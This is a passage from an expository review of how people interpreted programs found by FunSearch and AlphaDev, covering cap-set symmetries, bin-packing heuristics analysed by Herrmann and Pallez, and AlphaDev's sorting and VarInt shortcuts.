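The two FunSearch rows are the best evidence that reading the program helped, since the same system failed on I(15, 10) without the symmetry and succeeded with it. The table is less fair as a comparison between methods, because the SAT solver was given Tyrrell's constraints but not the new symmetry, and we can't tell how far it would have got with both. Even with the symmetry, FunSearch found the full I(15, 10) in only two of five runs, although all fifteen runs on the three admissible-set problems beat Tyrrell's bound.

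The discovery involved some luck, but perhaps less than one might think. Three of five runs on I(12, 7) found a full-size set without being told to look for symmetry, and all three sets were symmetric. The researchers say that fewer than 1% of full-size I(12, 7) sets are. This is roughly because exchanging the digits 1 and 2 throughout any one position keeps a set admissible, so each set belongs to a family of up to 4,096 variants. Only 16 of the 4,096 combinations of exchanges treat the three positions in every group alike, and the others will generally spoil the symmetry, which leaves about 0.4%.

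Romera-Paredes and colleagues give two reasons why the search might tend to find such rare sets. A symmetric set takes less information to specify, and the language model tends to write code that looks human-written. A loop that treats positions alike is short and conventional, and it produces symmetric priorities without anyone asking for them. If this is right, searching among programs made the insight more likely as well as easier to spot. However, three successful runs on one problem are weak evidence for a general rule.

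### What others have built since

Zhai and colleagues (2025) reused the symmetry in *X-evolve*, running a different language-model search directly on symmetric admissible sets. They matched FunSearch's results for I(15, 10) and A(24, 17), then found a partial set in A(27, 19) with 1,270,863 words, which raised the lower bound from 2.2202 to 2.2203. Their largest cap set of eight-entry vectors had 512 members, the same as FunSearch's.

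The 512-vector set has been used in the capacity problem after all. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, claims a bound of 2.2292, after Eric Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026. Lu's blocks are not cap sets, so the construction has to combine them in a way that prevents three points in a line. Lu deletes the first entry from each of the 512 vectors and builds the blocks starting from the 160 shortened vectors that then occur twice. If the claim holds, it improves the bound by far more than all of FunSearch's improvements combined. It deserves some caution until other people have checked it, because it comes from an independent researcher and depends on a long chain of computer checks. Like Holden, Lu works from the set and cites the FunSearch team's account of it. The argument does not use the priority function.

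Some mathematicians took up the general method instead of its results. In *Greedy capsets*, Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025) studied the reverse of FunSearch's greedy procedure. They started with all vectors of n entries and repeatedly removed one that lay on the most remaining lines. This always left 2^n vectors in a specific arrangement, which they describe exactly. For eight entries that is 256 vectors, half the size of FunSearch's set, but they completely understand what the procedure does.

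Mathematicians have also made progress without evolved programs. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proves that no single cap set can give the best possible bound through products alone. From any cap set, it constructs a longer one with a higher growth rate, using the simple words with one 0 that also appear in the capacity calculation above. Applied to the record of 2.2203, the theorem improves the 452nd decimal place. FunSearch and its successor improved the record without a general theorem, and finding larger admissible sets could not have settled whether products of a single cap set can ever be optimal.

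### Programs that nobody explained

The FunSearch team describes a loop in which people read a program, notice something and use it to refine the next search. They say the loop can be repeated, but they report completing it only once. Their supplement prints the priority functions that produced the better bounds, each with a caption but no interpretation.

The function for I(15, 10) compares each digit with up to six earlier ones and adds or subtracts amounts between 0.001 and 1. The function for A(24, 17) looks at the two preceding digits and the digit eight places back, and uses constants such as 0.95 and 0.02. In the function for A(21, 15), a variable named `coeff` starts at zero and never changes, so one line of the formula always adds nothing. A programmer can follow all three functions line by line, but following the code doesn't explain why these comparisons and constants lead to large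 admissible sets. The symmetry doesn't explain this either, because the skeleton now imposes the symmetry on every candidate.

The same is true of FunSearch's results on two related problems. The *corners problem* asks for large sets of pairs (x, y) that never contain (x, y), (x + d, y) and (x, y + d) together for any nonzero d. Romera-Paredes and colleagues raised the lower bound on the growth rate of the largest such sets from 3.391 to 3.421 for entries modulo 2, and from 7 to 7.280 for entries modulo 3. The function that produced the first bound contains several sixth powers, and its caption gives only the size of the resulting set.

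The other problem concerns communication over a noisy channel. The symbols of an alphabet are arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse each symbol with its two neighbours. The aim is to find as many words of a given length as possible that the receiver can't confuse with one another. The *Shannon capacity* measures how fast this number can grow with the length of the words. Among circles with an odd number of symbols, mathematicians know it for five but not for seven or more. With seven symbols and words of length five, FunSearch matched the record of 367 words. With eleven symbols and length four, it found 754 words, where the record was 748. The record-breaking function replaces the symbols 9 and 10 with 8, adds 81 different fixed vectors to the result, and sums remainders after division by 9, though it isn't obvious how 9 relates to a circle of eleven symbols.

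For nine symbols the function is very short, and one program matches the best known results for all lengths from three to seven. That is unusual. The mathematicians behind *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), who used FunSearch on a problem about permutations, report that programs evolved for fixed cases tend not to generalise well, although some of their own did. The FunSearch team left the nine-symbol program to mathematicians as an opportunity for further analysis. For a word with symbols x0, x1, x2 and so on, numbered from 0 to 8, it computes

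```
priority = (2·x2 − 4·x0 + x1) mod 9
         + (x0 + 2·x1 + 4·x2 + 8·x3 + ...) mod 9
```

The shortest case, words of length three, can be worked out with a few lines of arithmetic. Call the second remainder *s*. Multiplying x0 + 2·x1 + 4·x2 by 5 and reducing modulo 9 gives the first remainder, so the priority depends on *s* alone and is highest when *s* is 7. Of the 729 possible words, 81 have *s* = 7. If a receiver could confuse two of them, their symbols would differ by at most one step at each position, and the weighted sum would change by at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in either direction. It can't change by 9, and it can stay the same only if the two words are identical. So no two of the 81 words are confusable, and 81 is the best known result for this length. This argument fails for longer words because the first remainder still ignores every symbol after the third, so the second remainder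 no longer determines it.

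## Could experts understand the bin-packing heuristics?

FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics have had more sceptical readers than its cap-set programs, whose readers had mostly designed the search. Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez, two French computer scientists with experience in scheduling, published a close reading of the heuristics in October 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They could explain one of FunSearch's two best heuristics from its code, but had to work out the other largely by experiment.

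### What FunSearch gained over best fit

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch on online bin packing with first fit, which puts each item in the earliest-opened bin with room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin with room. They evolved a separate heuristic for each of two kinds of data.

Four of the test sets, OR1 to OR4, come from a standard library of packing problems. Their bins hold 150 units, and items come in whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely. Each set contains 20 sequences, with 120 items per sequence in OR1, 250 in OR2, 500 in OR3 and 1,000 in OR4. In the other tests, bins hold 100 units and item sizes follow a *Weibull distribution*, which here has a single peak, an average of about 40 and few very small items. The researchers chose it because it resembles many real scheduling problems.

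The table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound, as a percentage. The bound applies even to a method that sees all the items in advance, so an online rule generally can't reach it.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (1,000) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
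| Weibull (5,000) | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull (10,000) | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull (100,000) | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

With 100,000 items, the lower bound is roughly 40,000 bins. Best fit used about 1,500 more, and FunSearch's heuristic used about 12 more. These figures come from a single sequence of items, but FunSearch's lead over best fit is small for 120 items and grows consistently with the number of items.

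First fit and best fit are general-purpose rules that use no information about which sizes are likely. FunSearch's heuristics evolved on sequences with the same distribution of sizes as the test data, so the table compares specialised rules with general-purpose ones. Herrmann and Pallez point out that most theoretical work on online packing assumes an unknown distribution. They know of no earlier specialised rule for these data that could have served as a stronger baseline.

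### The lesson the team drew

Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that several of their heuristics use the fullest bin "only if the fit is very tight after placing the item", and otherwise typically choose a bin where more space would remain. This strategy avoids small gaps that no later item is likely to fill, such as the 18 or 19 units that best fit sometimes leaves on the OR data.

The paper illustrates the strategy with a short function. In this condensed version, `bins` lists the free space in every bin that has room for the item, including a new one:

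```python
score = 1000 - bins * (bins - item)
i = np.argmin(bins)                  # the fullest bin with room
score[i] *= item
score[i] -= (bins[i] - item) ** 4
```

Suppose an item of 38 arrives when two bins are open, with 50 and 62 units free. Best fit would put it into the first bin and leave 12 units that nothing can fill. The function gives the first bin a score of −5,536, the second −488 and a new bin −15,800, so the item goes into the second bin and leaves 24 units free. The function's last line causes this by subtracting 12⁴, or 20,736, from the first bin's score. If the first bin had 49 units free, the line would subtract only 11⁴, or 14,641, and the item would go there instead.

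The team's description fits, but it isn't enough to predict what the function does. Suppose the bin with 62 units free is the only one open. It is now the fullest bin with room, so the last two lines apply to it and its score drops to about −350,000. The function opens a new bin for the item, although it would have used the same open bin if a fuller one had been available. The researchers' comments on the printed code are accurate, including one saying that a line penalises the best-fit bin if the fit is not tight, but a reader could agree with all of them and still not expect the function to open a new bin here.

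### c12: ten conditions and two thresholds

FunSearch's best heuristic for the OR data, which Herrmann and Pallez call c12, is much easier to follow. It looks only at the gap, the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in, and finds the score in a chain of ten conditions:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
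| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

If several bins tie for the highest score, the item goes into the one that was opened first.

The distinctions in the middle of the table don't affect where items go. A new bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units free in it, so a new bin always scores 0.99. A bin where the item would leave 8 to 21 units scores less, so it never gets the item. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that removing five of the ten conditions would not change any placement. Under the other five, an item goes in the tightest-fitting bin if that leaves 7 units or fewer, and otherwise in the first bin where it would leave more than 21.

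For the item of 38, c12 scores the bin with 50 units free at 0.95 and the bin with 62 units free at 0.99. It therefore chooses the second bin and leaves 24 units free, like the function above. Only items of 20 to 24 fit there, which is 5 of the 81 possible sizes, or about 6% of items. About eleven more items would have to arrive for an even chance that at least one fits. If only the bin with 50 units free were open, c12 would start a new bin, which uses an extra bin now but allows a better use of the old one later.

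Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 does worse than best fit on average when there are fewer than 90 items. FunSearch's training sequences had 120 items. If they had been much shorter, the evaluator would probably have scored c12 below best fit, the rule the search started from.

The short rule differs slightly from c12. For example, c12 scores gaps of 4 and 5 equally and uses the older bin, while the short rule uses the fuller one. Herrmann and Pallez ran both on 1,000 sequences of 500 items. The two rules used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the sequences and differed by one bin on the rest. Both beat best fit by 2.0% on average. By the grades of understanding used here, c12 is readable, becomes predictable once a reader remembers the new bin, and can be explained by the size of the smallest item and the large number of items.

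Romera-Paredes and colleagues also print a simpler heuristic for the OR data, which does slightly worse than c12. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free, it works like this:

```
score = 1.56·b − s − 4·ln(b) + 0.16
if the score is above s, replace it with 0.56·s
choose the bin with the lowest score
```

It seems to have little in common with c12. However, all bins whose score exceeds the item size get the same new value, so the oldest of them wins, as in first fit. A fuller bin can beat them only if its score is below 0.56 times the item size. Working this out for a few sizes gives the same kind of rule as before, with two thresholds that rise with the size of the item:

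| Item size | Uses the tightest fit if the gap is at most | Otherwise needs a gap of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 15 |
| 38 | 9 | 22 |
| 60 | 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 11 | 41 |

None of these thresholds appears in the code. The table's first row also clearly shows a flaw that is hard to see in the formula, since a gap of 15 to 19 is too small for any item.

### c14: three lines and a neighbour

The best heuristic for the Weibull data, c14, has three lines of Python and a return statement. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free, where *m* is the largest free space in any bin, the three lines do this:

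```
line 1:  score = (b − m)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³
line 2:  if b > s, multiply the score by −1
line 3:  from each score but the first, subtract the previous bin's score
```

The first line gives each bin a positive number, which is large for a nearly full bin and small for a nearly empty one. The second line makes the number negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. If the function ended there, it would use a bin that the item fills exactly, and otherwise it would almost always start a new one.

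The third line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The list contains only bins with room for the current item, so the bin before a given one can change from one item to the next. Herrmann and Pallez write that their interpretation based on the code alone ends at this line.

A small case shows why. Suppose an item of 40 arrives, and two bins are open, with 45 and 62 units free. The first line gives them 76.9 and 38.6, and it gives a new bin 6.4. The final scores depend on which of the two bins comes first in the list:

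| Order in the list | Bin with 45 free | Bin with 62 free | New bin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, then 62 | −76.9 | 38.4 | 32.2 | item goes into the bin with 62 free |
| 62, then 45 | −38.4 | −38.6 | 70.5 | item starts a new bin |

The bins and the item are the same in both rows. The order of the bins doesn't matter in the packing problem, so a reader looking for a sensible strategy in the code is unlikely to expect it to affect the function's choice. If only one open bin has room for an item larger than one unit, the function uses that bin only if the item fills it exactly.

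The third line favours a bin that is fairly empty and follows a fairly full one, so Herrmann and Pallez compared c14 with *worst fit*, a rule that puts each item into the emptiest open bin. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and checked what worst fit would have done with each one. When both used an open bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often started a new bin where worst fit would not have. In those cases, worst fit would mostly have left less than about 20 units of space.

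From this they derived an approximate description of c14. An item goes into a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it goes into the emptiest open bin, provided more than about 20 units would remain. If there is no such bin, it goes into a new one. They warn that c14 departs non-negligibly from this description, so someone who learned the rule would still mispredict some of c14's placements.

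The threshold of 20 doesn't appear in the code, whose only numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and the function's actual threshold changes with the free space in the first bin. In the example with 45 units free in the first bin, the item goes into the second bin only if at least 21 units would remain there. With 42 units free in the first bin, the minimum is 19, and with 55 it is 28. The figure of about 20 summarises how c14 behaves over a long stream of Weibull items, so reading the code more carefully would not have revealed it.

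The strategy works for the same reason as c12. Only about 9% of the Weibull items are size 20 or smaller, so a gap of that size is hard to fill. Starting new bins early helps only if many items follow, and Herrmann and Pallez found that, relative to best fit, c14 does even worse than c12 on short sequences.

### The EoH heuristic

In 2024, Fei Liu and colleagues published *Evolution of Heuristics* (EoH), a search method in which a language model evolves a written description of each heuristic along with its code. They used the same five Weibull training sequences as FunSearch. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) describes EoH's best heuristic as combining a utilisation ratio, an adjustment and an exponentially decaying factor. This description lists the parts of the formula but doesn't explain what the heuristic does.

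Herrmann and Pallez found the EoH heuristic less opaque than c14, because a bin's score doesn't depend on other bins, but still hard to explain. Some algebra makes it clearer. If *s* is the item size, *b* the free space in the bin and *g* the gap, the score is

```
b / ((e^g + 0.7) × e^g)  +  s × √g / b  +  (0.8 if g > 3s, otherwise 0.3)
```

The factor s/b appears in the code as 1 − g/b, under the name utilisation. The first term is large when the gap is 0 or 1 and falls quickly towards zero as the gap grows. The second term is highest when the gap equals the item size. The third is the same for every bin unless the item is smaller than 25.

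For an item of 40, a new bin scores about 3.1, leaving out the constant 0.3. An exact fit scores 23.5, a gap of 1 scores 5.4 and a gap of 2 scores 2.0. The score then stays below that of a new bin until the gap reaches 27. The heuristic therefore puts the item in an open bin if the gap would be 0, 1 or at least 27, and otherwise starts a new bin. Items of 50 to 89 start a new bin unless they would leave at most one unit in an open one. This is again a rule with two thresholds, which a reader can find with a calculator, without running the program. Herrmann and Pallez were probably too pessimistic about this heuristic, though a reader has to do this work to see what rule the code follows.

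### Two numbers instead of a program

Herrmann and Pallez generalized the common principle into a family of rules with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. Their hand-written packing rule, with thresholds of 5 and 24, belongs to this family. The threshold *a* is the largest gap that counts as a tight fit, and *b* is roughly the smallest gap that the rule otherwise accepts. *ab-FirstFit* picks the first bin that meets the second threshold, and *ab-WorstFit* picks the emptiest.

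For each kind of data, they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best. The results were:

| Data | Best rule | Margin over FunSearch's heuristic | Margin over best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20 to 100, bins of 150 | ab-FirstFit, *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull, bins of 100 | ab-WorstFit, *a* = 1, *b* = 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

ab-WorstFit also beat the EoH heuristic by 0.15%. These margins are small. A sequence of 500 items from the OR distribution needs about 200 bins, so 0.71% is one or two bins, and 0.12% is close to a tie. But the new rules didn't have to win by much to support the argument. They match programs that came out of a very large search, and they consist of two numbers and a sentence of explanation. Many other pairs of thresholds did nearly as well, and all the tuning and testing took a few minutes on a laptop.

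Like c12 and c14, the rules work well only with many items and few small ones. Suppose bins hold 150 units and every item has a size of 6. With thresholds of 5 and 24, ab-FirstFit puts 21 items into a bin, leaving 24 units. Another item would leave 18, which is between the thresholds, so the rule starts a new bin. Each bin could hold 25 items, so the rule uses about 19% more bins than necessary. In general, Herrmann and Pallez give the worst case as c/(c − b) times the optimum, where *c* is the capacity of a bin and *b* is the larger threshold. Someone who understands the rule can predict this failure and lower *b*.

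The rules also did best on the other uniform and Weibull distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried, and on one of them c14 did too badly to fit on their chart. The comparison favours the new rules because the researchers tuned them for each distribution but left c12 and c14 unchanged. They acknowledge that any fixed pair of thresholds is as specialised as FunSearch's programs. However, people know which two numbers to change to adapt the new rules to another distribution.

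### How far the heuristics generalise

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their OR heuristic generalises, since it evolved on sequences of 120 items and did even better on longer ones. Sim and colleagues tested generalisation more broadly. They compared c12, c14, the EoH heuristic and two other evolved heuristics with five human-designed rules on 6,064 problems from 12 data sets, covering many bin capacities and ranges of item sizes.

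Best fit came first overall and had the lowest average excess on all but two of the data sets. c12 came second, and c14 came last. Over the whole collection, c14 used an average of 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit. It did best on only one of the 6,064 problems.

The two thresholds may explain why c12 held up so much better. They are fixed at 7 and 21 units, but in most of the data sets a bin holds 1,000 units or more. A gap of 21 units is a tiny part of such a bin, so c12 rarely rejects a bin. It behaves much like first fit, with a preference for very tight fits. It therefore probably ranks well because its specialised strategy has little effect on most of these data sets, not because the strategy works on all of them.

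Within the OR distribution, the evidence is more favourable to FunSearch. Sim and colleagues also generated new sequences of items sized 20 to 100, each ordered so that one heuristic would win. On sequences made for other heuristics, c12 came within 2% of the winner 77% of the time, compared with 53% for best fit. So c12 handles unfamiliar item orders and longer sequences, but its advantage depends on the range of item sizes it evolved for.

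Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved heuristics by adjusting their constants with a standard tuning program, but c12's excess on OR4 rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, worse than best fit. The program treated every threshold in the chain of conditions as a separate number to adjust and had only five sequences to learn from. Herrmann and Pallez knew that only two of the thresholds mattered much, and they improved on c12 with a simple search over pairs of values. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that understanding a heuristic makes it easier to improve.

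### Did it help to have the code?

Herrmann and Pallez argue that they had to study c14 just as they would have studied a complete black box. They had scheduling expertise, made several attempts, and report only the successful ones. If experts have to watch a program's choices to find out what it does, they could do the same with a neural network. Herrmann and Pallez therefore reject the claim that FunSearch's programs are interpretable in the case of c14, both in the FunSearch team's sense and in the sense of being able to predict a method's results.

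This is slightly overstated. By their own account, they compared c14 with worst fit because of what they had seen in the third line. They also learned from the code that c14 always chooses an exact fit, and which information a bin's score depends on. Someone with only a record of c14's choices would have had to guess all this. Still, the code gave them only ideas to test, which is much less than one might expect from three lines of Python.

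Herrmann and Pallez also concede that their study follows the loop the FunSearch team proposed, in which people read a program and use what they notice, and that it seems to support this way of working. The team's remark about tight fits already contained a rough form of the idea behind the new rules, but it lacked the thresholds, the conditions under which the strategy works, and a rule that someone could adapt to other data.

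Herrmann and Pallez also concede that it may have helped them to know in advance that something better than best fit existed, which researchers normally don't know. They call this a major advantage but don't count it as insight from the programs. That seems a fair description of c14's contribution, since it showed how much improvement was possible on the Weibull data but little about how to achieve it.

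Few others seem to have tried to learn from these heuristics. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the heuristics themselves. Researchers who worked on the problem mostly designed better searches and compared the results with best fit. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) likewise uses online bin packing as one of its test problems. The language model receives a prompt containing earlier priority functions, their scores, and an instruction to return only code "without explanation".

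### Were the problems new, and was this a discovery?

Herrmann and Pallez suspect that people had not found these rules before because nobody had looked. They know of no earlier work on online packing where item sizes follow a known Weibull distribution, or a known uniform distribution with a minimum above zero. They suggest that perhaps nobody thought the question important, or someone solved it and considered the answer too simple to publish. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, by contrast, call the distributions well studied. Part of the disagreement comes from the use of the OR problems, which are standard benchmarks but were designed for offline packing, where all the items are known in advance.

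At least one earlier paper had studied such cases, so the claim that nobody had is too strong. In *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, Özcan and Parkes (2011) looked at online packing with item sizes drawn uniformly from a range with a positive minimum, for example items of 10 to 20 in bins of 40. They used a genetic algorithm to fill in a table with one score for each combination of item size and free space. Each search took about a minute on an ordinary computer, and the resulting tables packed significantly better than first fit and best fit. Özcan and Parkes also tried to understand why, but the tables had a "spiky" structure that didn't resemble any simple formula, and they could explain it only in part.

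This earlier work weakens both sides' claims to novelty. Computer search had beaten best fit on problems of this type twelve years before FunSearch. Özcan and Parkes had also defined a bin as closed once its remaining space is too small for any possible item, which is the concept behind Herrmann and Pallez's explanation. But *CHAMP* (Asta, Özcan and Parkes, 2016) gives a reason to care about such specialised problems. Users often have items with particular characteristics that may change over time, so a cheap way to produce a new heuristic without hiring an expert would be useful. This practical benefit doesn't require anyone to understand the heuristic.

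Herrmann and Pallez object most strongly to the words "mathematical discoveries" in the title of the FunSearch paper. In their view, better performance is not enough for a mathematical discovery, which must also be new and significant and come with conceptual or theoretical understanding. They see no evidence of this for bin packing and point out that the later papers whose heuristics beat c14 didn't claim any mathematical discovery. They wonder whether the title was meant to attract attention and how it got through peer review. Still, they call the use of language models in genetic algorithms original and the technical contribution valuable.

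Herrmann and Pallez's criticism is largely right about bin packing, but the FunSearch paper claims less there than they suggest. Its abstract claims the first discoveries made with language models on "established open problems", which in context means cap sets. For bin packing, it claims only that FunSearch found new heuristics that improve on widely used baselines, which is true for the data the team tested. Herrmann and Pallez did not examine the cap-set results, so their study leaves open whether those deserve to be called mathematical discoveries.

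## What did programmers learn from AlphaDev's sorting routines?

AlphaDev builds programs from processor instructions, which are harder to read line by line than FunSearch's Python functions because they have no descriptive names or comments. But the DeepMind team found a shortcut in the sorting routines that can be explained in one sentence, and LLVM's C++ library now includes it as a short function. Other researchers have since checked the claims that the routines are the shortest and fastest possible, and those claims have held up less well than the shortcut.

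### Sorting three numbers in 18 instructions

Programs that sort long lists often split them into smaller and smaller pieces, then sort the smallest pieces with a special routine made for just a few numbers. A program can call this routine many thousands of times while sorting one long list, so even a tiny speedup may be worthwhile.

The routine copies the numbers from memory into *registers*, the few storage places inside the processor where it can work on them. It then rearranges the numbers and copies them back. AlphaDev's routines for a fixed number of inputs use three kinds of instruction:

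- `mov` copies a value from one place to another.
- `cmp` compares two values and records the result.
- `cmov`, a conditional move, copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result, such as "less than".

Such a routine is *branchless*, meaning it runs the same instructions in the same order for every input. Code with if-statements can be slower, because modern processors start running the branch they predict will be taken and lose time when the prediction is wrong.

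The human benchmarks were *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that sorts any input of a given length. For three numbers it can work like this:

1. Put the second and third numbers in order.
2. Put the first and third numbers in order.
3. Put the first and second numbers in order.

For example, 7, 5, 2 becomes 7, 2, 5, then 5, 2, 7, and finally 2, 5, 7.

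On x86 processors, which most desktop computers use, each step takes four instructions. A conditional move overwrites its destination, so the routine first copies one of the two numbers to a spare register. It then compares them and makes two conditional moves. Every number also needs one instruction to load it and one to store it, which gives the lengths of the human benchmarks:

| Numbers to sort | Steps in the network | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
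|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 × 4 + 6 = 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 × 4 + 8 = 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 × 4 + 10 = 46 | 42 |

With a modified version of the system, Mankowitz and colleagues also saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

### The search as a game

The team set up the search as a single-player game. The program starts empty, and each move appends one instruction. After every move, the evaluator runs the unfinished program on all the test inputs. AlphaDev then receives the program so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory. The reward depends on how well the outputs match the correctly sorted numbers, and it also includes either a penalty for length or the program's measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves.

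A neural network estimates which instruction is likely to be a good next move and how well the game will turn out. A *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these estimates to try out many continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, before AlphaDev chooses an instruction. The network then trains on the finished games and gets better at predicting what the search would choose. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games such as chess and Go. Training took at most two days.

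AlphaDev uses no language model and does not start from a human program, so nothing steers it towards code that resembles what people write. But it favours short programs much more strongly than FunSearch does. When the reward includes the length penalty, each extra instruction lowers the reward, so the best routines are unlikely to contain useless lines.

The evaluator's test effectively proves that a sorting routine is correct. The routines contain no fixed numbers to compare the inputs with, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers can come in 13 different orders, counting ties, and a routine that handles all 13 can sort any three numbers. But the number of orders grows quickly, to 541 for five numbers and 47,293 for seven.

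The team therefore looked for a faster test for the longer routines. By a classical theorem, a sorting network works for all inputs if it sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s. While designing the search, Mankowitz and colleagues found that this is not true of assembly programs in general. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts every sequence of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They then proved that the faster test is reliable if the conditional moves satisfy an extra condition, and built this condition into the search for routines that sort six to eight numbers.

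People also wrote rules that shrank AlphaDev's search by preventing wasted moves, without specifying how to sort. AlphaDev had to start using registers in a fixed order, and it could not make two comparisons in a row, because the second would erase the result of the first. Another rule allowed it to read each memory location only once. At least one run must have relaxed that rule, since a 17-instruction routine that the team published reads one of the numbers twice.

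To see what the neural network contributed, the researchers compared AlphaDev with *stochastic search*, which makes random edits to a program and mostly keeps those that improve it. Starting from an empty program, stochastic search failed to find the best routine for three, four or five numbers. When it started from a good sorting program, such as a sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for all three and needed less computation. AlphaDev's main advantage on these simple routines was therefore that it didn't need a human solution to start from. On programs with branches, AlphaDev did better, examining at most 12 million programs while stochastic search examined up to 31 trillion.

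### The swap move

One of AlphaDev's 17-instruction routines is short enough to read in full. Here it is in plain notation, with A, B and C for the three numbers in memory and p, q, r and s for the registers:

```
load   q = B
load   r = C
load   s = C
compare s with q
  if s >= q:  r = q        # r: smaller of B and C
  if s <  q:  s = q        # s: larger of B and C
copy   q = s
load   p = A
compare q with p
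  if q >= p:  q = p        # q: smaller of A and the old s
  if q <  p:  s = p        # s: largest of all three
store  s in third place
compare p with r           # p is still A
  if p <= r:  q = r        # q: middle number
  if p >  r:  p = r        # p: smallest number
store  q in second place
store  p in first place
```

The first two comparisons do the same work as the first two steps of the sorting network. The network would then compare q with r and need a copy before swapping them. AlphaDev's routine instead compares r with A itself, which is still in register p, and doesn't need the copy.

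Mankowitz and colleagues call this the *swap move*. To see why it works, suppose that the first step is complete, and call the numbers now in second and third place B and C, so that B ≤ C. The remaining steps of the network compute the left-hand column, and AlphaDev's version computes the right-hand one:

| Place | Sorting network | Swap move |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
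| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

Since C is at least as large as B, leaving C out can't change the minimum. With 5, 2, 7, the swap move correctly gives 2, 5, 7. It fails with 5, 7, 2 because the second and third numbers are in the wrong order. It puts min(5, 7) = 5 first, max(2, 7) = 7 second, and max(5, 2) = 5 third, so the 2 is lost.

When B and C are already in order, comparing A with B also shows how to find the second-smallest number. If A is larger than B, then B comes first and the smaller of A and C comes second. Otherwise A comes first and B second. A reader who follows this can say what the routine will do with any three numbers and why it is correct. The idea can also be stated without the code ("if two of the three numbers are in order, the larger one can't be the smallest of all"). The swap move therefore meets all four grades of understanding.

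Removing the copy saves very little, though. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) explain that many processors handle a copy between registers by relabelling the registers, without moving any data. The copy still takes up space and the processor still has to decode it, but removing almost any other instruction would save more.

### The copy move, VarSort4 and VarInt

The team found a similar shortcut in a routine for eight numbers and called it the *copy move*. One part of the network takes four numbers, A, B, C and D, and puts max(B, min(A, C, D)) in second place. AlphaDev's version leaves out D, which saves an instruction. This is safe whenever D ≥ min(A, C), and, as with the swap move, earlier steps guarantee the necessary order. For example, both versions turn 4, 1, 6, 5 into 1, 4, 6, 5, and later steps finish the sorting. If D were 2 instead of 5, the original would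 give 1, 2, 6, 4, but the shortcut would give 1, 4, 6, 4 and lose the 2.

VarSort4 sorts up to four numbers, so it needs branches to find out how many there are. The human benchmark checks the number of inputs and calls a separate sorting network for two, three or four. When there are three or four numbers, AlphaDev's program sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine then inserts it in the right place among them. Mankowitz and colleagues call this a completely different approach, although it is close to insertion sort, which programming students learn early on. The plan doesn't depend on any particular instruction, and programmers can understand it from a flow diagram.

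When the team rewarded short programs, AlphaDev found a version of VarSort4, which sorts up to four numbers, with 37 instructions instead of the benchmark's 66. But short programs aren't always fast when there are branches. Among correct programs, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98 for the fixed-size routines the researchers measured, but −0.02 for VarSort4 and −0.68 for routines that sort up to five numbers, where longer programs tended to be faster. The researchers therefore ran a separate search that rewarded measured speed, and its version of VarSort4 took about 5% less time than the benchmark. In a small programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's was faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

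The team also tried AlphaDev on *VarInt*, a format that Google uses to store whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and a *continuation bit* that shows whether another byte follows. A program that reads the format normally needs one instruction to test this bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's program does both by adding −128. In VarInt, the number 300 begins with the byte 10101100, or 172. Adding −128 gives 44, the same byte with its continuation bit cleared. If the bit had been 0, the result would have been negative. The processor automatically records whether a result is negative, so later instructions can use that information without a separate test.

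AlphaDev's VarInt routine has 27 instructions instead of 31 and runs about three times as fast as the benchmark on single values. Most of that speedup more likely comes from avoiding the branches in the human routine, since having four fewer instructions can hardly account for it. The evidence that the routine is correct is weaker than for sorting, because the evaluator used 80 examples rather than every possible case.

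### From assembly to the C++ library

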